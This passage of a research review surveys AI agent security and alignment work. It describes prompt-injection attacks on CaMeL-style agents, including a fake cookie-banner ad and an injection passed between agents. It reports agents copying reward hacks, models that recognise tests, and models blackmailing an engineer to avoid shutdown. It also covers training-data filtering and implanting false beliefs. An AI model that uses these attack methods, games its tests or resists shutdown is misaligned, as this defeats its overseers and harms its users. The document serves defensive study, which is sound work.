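CaMeL protects users from outsiders who plant text, and it assumes that the planner can be trusted. The labels would restrict a scheming planner to some extent, but a program can get round them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example of a program that reveals whether a customer's bank balance is high. The program starts with a public variable set to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable never receives a secret label. The program then sends an email if the variable is still true, so the email's arrival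 reveals that the balance is high.

Garby and colleagues found another leak in how CaMeL retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it. They built a replacement with a machine-checked proof that labels follow the data everywhere.

### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. In the attacked version, some emails, files and web pages contain hostile instructions.

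CaMeL blocks nearly all of these attacks, but estimates of how many tasks it completes vary widely. *ConfGuard* (2026) gives a figure of 77%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to its own set-up and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, and the choice of model also makes a large difference.

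Garby and colleagues found that enabling CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Without them, the planner's program is still safe from outside instructions, but a false address can end up in an email. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL without policies, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the design around it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on the same agent. The agent completed 33% of the harmless tasks with the policy from FIDES, a CaMeL-like system that tracks both trust and secrecy, and 63% with a policy based on where each piece of data came from. It completed 84% with only AgentDojo's own defence, a simpler form of least privilege in which a model reads the request and decides beforehand which tools the agent may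 use. But limiting the tools can't stop an attack that needs only the permitted ones, such as sending the right document to the wrong person.

Policies also require people's attention. Someone has to write and update them, and Willison worries that users who constantly have to approve actions will start approving everything. The planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) needs less human approval than FIDES and completes a similar or larger share of tasks.

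Some of the design's limitations come from the separation itself, because the planner has to commit to a program before it has seen any of the data. It can't carry out a request such as "do what the letter from my accountant asks" because the letter's contents would then determine which actions the system takes, and the design prevents that.

The difficulty is greater for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so its program has to cover whatever might appear there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got this to work by having the program query the reader before each action, for instance to check whether a cookie banner is in the way. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo.

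Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That means the protected agent completed 62 of the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, with up to five attempts at each. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31, or 28%.

Attackers can also exploit what appears on the screen. A click's effect depends on what is under the cursor, so it is hard to write a policy for clicks. The planner will usually include a step for dismissing cookie banners, so Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like one. The reader identified the ad as a banner, and the program clicked it as planned, which opened the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, because the attacker influences which part of the plan runs without adding anything to it. Checking the screen against the page's code or a second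 model didn't reliably prevent it.

### Passing work between agents

Companies increasingly divide a task among several specialized agents, with an orchestrator assigning the work. This makes least privilege easier to apply, since the agent that searches the database and the one that sends email don't need each other's permissions. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the system as a whole.

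In one example, a user asks a system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker has put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never read this instruction. But the orchestrator pastes the summary, which contains the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner reads the attacker's instruction and so adds a step to send the email.

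Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that the problem can arise in any hierarchy of two or more agents that includes a tool returning untrusted text, provided the agents can use tool output when they write instructions to one another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The first is a plain instruction, such as "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content". The second contains the recipient and the content as variables, which the receiving agent's planner can refer to but not read. The interpreter blocks a request if the instruction contains anything that came from a tool.

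They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among two to four specialist agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. How much the defenses reduced task completion depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
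|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The two models that most needed protection, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about two-thirds of their completed tasks. GPT-5.5 lost about a quarter and gained no measurable protection, because no attack on it had succeeded before. It may still need protection, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks successfully attacked every leading model. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and this partly explains its low scores. Of the tasks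 it didn't refuse, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with multi-CaMeL.

Many of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. In a separate test on industrial maintenance, an agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The agent above it had already written its program and continued without detecting the substitution.

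### What agents pick up from one another

Agents can mislead one another even when nobody attacks them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that any mechanism several users share is a potential path for information between them, and agents working in teams often share a record of what each has done.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads through such a record. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

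When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always keep other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Even though the cheats were labeled as rejected, agents could still learn a working method from the record.

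Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The results depended heavily on the problem. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but on the second, no agent copied the planted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

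The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread among agents through a shared message board. The board's contribution is unclear, since agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid's results support limiting what agents see of one another's work, but the study didn't test compartmentalisation as a safeguard. The closest experiment tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting a new agent with a short handover note may therefore remove most of the influence, though Vaid didn't try this in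 a working team. The study also leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Isolating agents wouldn't prevent the first cheating, because a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

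Agents also use shared channels to warn one another. When honest agents in the large networks posted messages about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, a warning in the group chat cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Timing mattered, because 82% of agents still cheated when the warning came after the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. A developer who stopped agents from seeing one another's messages would block these warnings as well as the cheats, so it may be better to hide agents' code from one another but still let them chat.

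## Withholding knowledge that could help a model scheme

Unlike misuse, scheming requires the model itself to have a motive to work against its developers, an understanding of its own situation, and the means to act without its overseers noticing. A developer might weaken any of these by withholding the relevant information.

| Withheld material | Examples | What its absence might weaken |
|---|---|---|
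| Accounts of safety measures | Research on how developers detect and restrain misbehaving models | The means, because the model wouldn't know what it had to get past |
| Stories of AIs misbehaving | Science fiction, news and research papers about rogue AIs | The motive, because the model wouldn't learn to expect such conduct from an AI |
| Facts about the model's own testing and deployment | How a particular test works, or how the company uses the model after release | Its understanding of its situation, because it couldn't tell when someone was checking its behaviour |

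Chen and colleagues, whose filter targeted information about weapons, suggested that filtering training data could also address scheming. Developers would remove research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. The resulting models might be less able to scheme and less inclined to try. Such documents are a concern because a model may act on something it read in training even when its prompt doesn't mention it, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

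### Removing safety research

In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Millidge (2023) argued that a model with hidden aims would need a lot of specific knowledge to deceive its overseers. It would have to know that it was in training, how training worked, what its overseers rewarded and watched for, and that it would later operate with fewer restrictions. Much of this is in the text that companies train on. Millidge thought a model without most of this knowledge would be unlikely to fool even a moderately competent team at the first attempt.

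The proposal was to remove documents from the training data about how such models work and how to detect misaligned ones, meaning models whose aims differ from those their developers intended. The crudest version would delete entire forums devoted to AI safety and the main archive of machine-learning papers. Millidge guessed this would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material. One reader replied that removing whole sites was too crude to do much good, and suggested having a language model search the data for a few narrow topics, such as how people will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that a filter could be more selective.

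A model without this material would be a poor assistant for safety researchers. Millidge's answer was to train the model without it, test whether the model is safe, and only then fine-tune it on safety research under close supervision. Some details, such as the exact procedures for testing models, would stay hidden even then. The plan depends on tests that can distinguish a safe model from one pretending to be safe, though the filtering is supposed to make such tests more reliable. Millidge was less worried that filtering would reduce the model's general ability, at least if developers removed only the forums, because the forums make up a tiny part of the training data.

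Two years earlier, Christiano had objected to a similar idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). The aim was to train a model to answer questions honestly when it could earn the same reward by predicting what a person would say. Hiding information about people, and some details of the training process, would make that prediction harder. But Christiano expected information to leak, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think. The approach would also depend on keeping "a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly-sophisticated ML system". Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the model understood people and its own training well.

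Security engineers call this weakness security through obscurity. A good lock stays secure when burglars know its design, as long as they don't have the key. Some of what Millidge wanted to hide is easier to protect than the rest. A particular test scenario works like a key, since the developer can keep it private and replace it if it leaks. It is already public that developers test their models, and roughly what they look for, so that information is more like the lock's design.

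Millidge considered that a very capable AI might infer the missing facts, but argued that nobody knew whether it could and that trying to withhold them would take little effort. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now.

### Removing stories of misbehaving AIs

Stories about AI may affect a model's motives as well as its knowledge. A language model learns to predict text, so when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs in its training data. If most of those AIs deceive people or seek power, people who write about their fears of AI could help cause the behaviour they fear. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

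*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) was the first controlled study of the idea, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. A blocklist filter removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, about as much as the strong virology filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

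Two other models were trained on all the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their data. These were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, stories and film plots in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the aligned action (the one its developers would want) in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

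The researchers then gave each model 4,174 imaginary situations and asked it to choose between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on textbook chapters. The artificial documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether anything the models learned from the documents carried over to other situations.

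| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. Adding aligned examples reduced them by 36 and 34 points. A model trained on the aligned examples did about as well with filtering as without it. Once the training data includes enough about AIs behaving well, removing stories about AIs behaving badly seems to contribute little.

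Each question has only two options, so a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, so it may reflect confusion more than a tendency to misbehave, and the misaligned examples only moved the score to about chance level. The filtered model's lower score is harder to explain by confusion, because the two models had nearly the same general ability.

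The questions also spell out both options, and picking the right one is much easier than behaving well in the middle of a long task when nobody has pointed out the temptation. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, but their models were too small for realistic tasks with tools. They also trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the results. The textbook questions aren't very different from the other set, since the same model wrote both from similar material.

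#### After further training

The benefit of the aligned examples persisted when Tice and colleagues turned the models into assistants. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations, then trained it to favour the better answer in each of 270,000 pairs. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned examples. The safety examples used in fine-tuning mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception by the model, so training that targeted deception directly might have narrowed the gap.

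Surprisingly, the model trained on additional stories of misaligned AIs ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has learned a lot about it. If so, filtering could make later safety training less effective.

Adding examples is also more convenient than filtering, which has to start early in pretraining to have its full effect. When Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. A developer could therefore improve an existing model this way. However, the examples reduced general ability more than filtering did, lowering the average score on seven benchmarks by two to four points rather than one.

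In *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment at OpenAI with a more capable model, similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy of the model read 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another read the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third read neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

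On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents had similar effects, and the copies that had read them did at least as well as the one that had read neither. In one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did better than the one that had read about aligned AIs. On tasks with tools, the three didn't differ significantly on average. Korbak and colleagues suggest that either kind of document may simply make alignment a more prominent subject for the model.

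Korbak and colleagues didn't test filtering, and all three copies had already been trained on whatever their pretraining data contained about AI. Still, if stories about misaligned AIs have little lasting effect on a capable model's behavior, removing them may have little effect too. The main reason for caution is that they added 340 million tokens, while the filter in the original study removed tens of billions.

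A model might also acquire a motive for scheming from something other than reading. Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now thinks reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment. In this training, a model practises tasks, and behaviour that earns a good score becomes more likely. Fine-tuning can also be a source, because examples with one narrow flaw sometimes make a model misbehave broadly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested having an AI read the fine-tuning data beforehand and flag examples likely to cause this. Removing those examples improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

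### The case against hiding misbehaviour

Despite the lower scores, Tice's team doesn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. One of the researchers said in an online exchange that adding good examples works much better, and that filtering would probably leave models with a very poor understanding of AI. Such models would be less useful for safety research and could give policymakers and the public bad advice about the risks of advanced AI.

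Another participant argued that filtering could backfire during later training. The example was reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task as intended. A model that has never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often, but in a long training run it may find a hack anyway and be rewarded for it. The filter would have removed most of the text from which the model could learn which AI behaviour people consider good or bad. Without that context, the hack may be more likely to make the model misaligned in other ways, and the model may be less likely to correct itself. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the odd finding that a model behaved better after fine-tuning if it had been trained on additional stories of misaligned AIs.

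Tice and colleagues note that their aligned examples often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. They still think narrower filters could be useful, for instance to remove detailed writing about how developers monitor models, or especially harmful examples of AI behaviour.

Members of the same group later tried teaching a model about misbehaviour while confining the misbehaviour to settings marked by an invented word. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added the word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave for research purposes when the word is present but behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned it to give risky medical, financial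 and sports advice, with the word in its instructions, and tested it without the word.

In the most direct comparison, the model that had read the documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. But prompts resembling those in the fine-tuning brought some of the misbehaviour back, and the results didn't replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler technique worked as well or better. The researchers included an explicit instruction to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, then left it out afterwards.

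### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Anthropic has also tried to change what models expect of AIs by adding material. This work began with a problem described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional workplace dilemmas and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what caused this behavior in Claude 4 and how to correct it.

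Researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any tool use. In the blackmail scenario, the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, but the researchers responded by adding better stories and explanations rather than removing the bad stories.

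Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

The most efficient training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, looked quite different from the tests. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the reasoned examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of safety tests. Most of the effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

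In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate tests, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI experiment, in which documents about aligned AIs had little effect on a model's behaviour. One explanation is that OpenAI used stories about invented AIs facing specific choices, while Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character in detail. Another is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded skill at reasoning tasks. Good examples may therefore need support from later training to have a lasting effect on a capable model.

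Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare their methods with filtering, so their results don't show that an ignorant model would behave worse. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, and they can't rule out misbehaviour in situations they didn't test.

Their experiments did benefit from one kind of ignorance, since the models couldn't have learned about the blackmail scenario in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, trained on scenarios similar to the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Keeping a test out of the training data therefore makes its results more informative.

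### Whether a model can stay ignorant of its tests

Developers can keep a particular scenario secret, but it is much harder to hide from a model that it is in some kind of test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise from a real need. The share of answers that pointed to a test became the record's score. The researchers then measured how well these scores separated the two groups:

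AUROC = P(test record scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

Here P is the probability that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one test record and one real record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Even at 0.89, a model ranks about one pair in nine wrongly, so a scheming model that relied on these judgements would still make mistakes.

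These figures probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. The figures also depend on the models having answered honestly, and the real records came from public sources that may not resemble a company's traffic. Many of the tests were public benchmarks, so filtering out descriptions of them might make them harder to recognize. But the records themselves also contain clues. One question was whether an exchange had the spontaneous phrasing and informal tone of real use, which a model could judge without having read about tests.

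Models can also start mentioning tests more often without reading more about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Although this training contained no alignment tasks, when the researchers gave the model alignment tests, the share of samples in which its written reasoning identified them as such rose from 2% to 20.6% during the training.

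Pretraining was over by then, so additional text probably doesn't explain the rise. The model may still have drawn on text it had seen earlier, and putting a filtered model through the same training would help show how much that mattered. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about how a task is graded generally helps a model earn rewards. If so, enough reinforcement learning would tend to produce such thinking no matter what developers had removed from the data, which is the kind of failure Christiano anticipated in his objection.

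Keeping a model ignorant of tests wouldn't necessarily make it behave better. In Anthropic's experiments, a model misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described a similar pattern, in which removing a model's awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. A model that couldn't recognise tests might therefore get worse results in them, but its developers would learn more about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, which they need to know before releasing it.

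Newer models don't always mention tests more often than older ones. According to Forkast, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, partly because of changes to the mix of its pretraining data, but acknowledges that the model's awareness of tests limits what the alignment results can establish.

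## Teaching false information in place of dangerous knowledge

A model with a gap in its knowledge may reveal the gap, for example by answering that it can't explain some step, and an attacker can then look for that step elsewhere. A model that confidently describes the wrong step could waste months of the attacker's time. Some researchers have therefore proposed training models on falsehoods about dangerous subjects instead of only leaving the facts out.

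In *Deluding AIs*, a short talk on controlling AI systems, Evans (2025) suggested weapons as one subject on which developers might deceive a model. Most of the other suggestions concern scheming. Developers might convince a model that nobody reads its chain of reasoning, so that it keeps writing its real plans there. Or they might convince it that a very powerful AI is watching everything it does.

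Evans called the idea very speculative. Deceiving a model may be unethical. It may also make the model behave strangely, because it is hard to predict everything that follows from a false belief. The model might discover the deception by noticing a conflict in its training data, which usually contains evidence against a false claim even after filtering, or by realising that some of the documents come from a dubious source. If it has to reason at length in writing to work this out, overseers can watch for such reasoning and pause the model, but the deception probably won't work if the model can do so without writing anything down.

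### How developers implant a false claim

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described how they implanted false claims in models at Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues later used the same technique to teach Claude about its constitution, but there the documents weren't meant to deceive. One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The process has five steps:

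1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and list its key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model suggests types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, and then ideas for particular documents.
3. The language model writes several documents for each idea, then revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
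4. The researchers fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more pretraining data.
5. They test whether the model now relies on the claim.

Wang and colleagues treat a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. Their easiest tests are multiple-choice questions. In the hardest, the model sees descriptions of both the true and the false version and decides which is more likely. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but recognised it as false when shown both versions.

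The researchers then taught the model false information about four dangerous topics: making ricin, methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails, and breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. The model still refused ordinary requests for help with these. When they got past its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples, it almost always gave the false information. Its general abilities were roughly unchanged, and its college chemistry score didn't fall.

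However, the training may have weakened the model's refusals. An automated search for jailbreaks failed against the original model but succeeded against the retrained one, although it obtained only false answers. Those answers also have to convince the attacker. Wang and colleagues published a sample Molotov cocktail recipe containing orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves, which would fool almost nobody. They leave open whether attackers could find the truth by comparing several answers, or whether a model with search tools could still help attackers. They also didn't test whether fine-tuning could recover the true information, as it has with most unlearning methods.

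### How firmly the beliefs hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared synthetic documents with two simpler methods: stating the claim persuasively in the model's prompt and editing the weights associated with a particular fact. The edits had little effect on the model's answers to related questions. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

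Fine-tuning on documents had a more lasting effect. The models usually stuck to the false claim even when the prompt included a warning that they had just learned something false, or when a second model argued against it for four turns. Having Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think critically for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. It sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

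The researchers also used probes to check whether the model's internal activity still distinguished the false claims from true ones. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, included implanted claims in the probes' training data, and tested each probe on a claim it hadn't seen.

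| Kind of false claim | Example | Does the belief survive challenge? | Do the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | In two cases out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
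| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A wrong step in a laboratory procedure most resembles the technical falsehoods. A model would probably act on it, but would still represent it differently from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. Synthetic documents contain more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected traces of that. But they worry that a sufficiently intelligent model could use such traces to infer which of its beliefs are false. Someone who had downloaded the weights might be able to do the same with a probe.

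A model can also learn a false claim without using it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that this was one of the biggest problems in their work at Apollo Research. Their models could recite a claim when asked about it directly, but ignored it in a task where it mattered. Slocum and colleagues had marked each synthetic document with a special tag and mixed in ordinary web pages, so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and sometimes the web pages, to make the claim come up more often. Without the web pages, though, the model may more easily recognise the claim as false.

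A model might recognise synthetic documents as a dubious source because they repeat details. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the synthetic data.

In the newest experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a separate training run for each claim. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about many invented facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing the fact, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model treated the fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. These beliefs held up less well when challenged than those from a separate training run.

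Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they know more and are better at noticing conflicts. Earlier tests found no such trend. Belief in obvious falsehoods stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed implanted claims at least as deeply as smaller ones. But these models are all far weaker than today's best, so the tests are weak evidence of whether a leading model would be fooled.

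### The corrupted biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues tried to falsify a much larger body of knowledge. They hoped false biology would make their filtered models even harder to retrain, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in WMDP's forget set in two ways.

In the weak version, Claude left common knowledge alone but replaced technical terms, important numbers and the names of organisms and genes in the advanced material, sometimes with invented words. The text was meant to seem plausible to a non-expert. One sample describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped, with small, orange, square colonies. In the strong version, Claude kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about biological threats with school-level material about the parts of a cell, which made the text partly nonsensical. The researchers then mixed these altered papers into the last phase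 of pretraining.

The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Otherwise they did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two explanations. The papers may have made the models more familiar with biological concepts, and so better at guessing answers from clues in the test. The papers also may not have taught any coherent false belief, because Claude rewrote each one separately. If one paper names the wrong receptor for a virus and the next names a different wrong one, the model has no consistent error to learn. Wang and colleagues avoided this by basing all the documents about a claim on the same description. The weak version may also have taught the models some true biology, since Claude had left the common knowledge in place.

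A smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models also largely failed. The researchers trained the models on answers to harmful requests that Claude had rewritten to be cooperative but incompetent, and the training did little to prevent jailbreaks.

These failures are consistent with Anthropic's result, which covered only four topics and tested what a jailbroken model would output. Falsifying a whole field is much harder. For virology, a developer would have to invent an alternative version that was consistent across thousands of documents and didn't clash too obviously with the rest of biology. The more it clashed, the more it would resemble the obvious falsehoods that models tend to detect.

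### Effects on honest answers

An implanted false belief is useful only if it also changes the model's answers to related questions, but honest users ask some of those questions too. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. False virology could mislead someone working on a vaccine. Wang and colleagues found no sign of damage to neighbouring subjects in a preliminary check, but say more work is needed.

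*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post about two small Llama models, looked for wider damage. It used a probe that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true:

p = σ(w · x)

Here x is the internal activity for the statement, w is the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Before any fine-tuning, the larger model averaged 0.90 on plainly true statements and 0.02 on plainly false ones, a gap of 0.88. The gap shrank to 0.78 after training on the false baking advice, 0.73 after documents about an invented dwarf planet, and 0.67 after documents claiming that the answers to sums depend on where you are. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on genuine mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood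 may not be the only cause.

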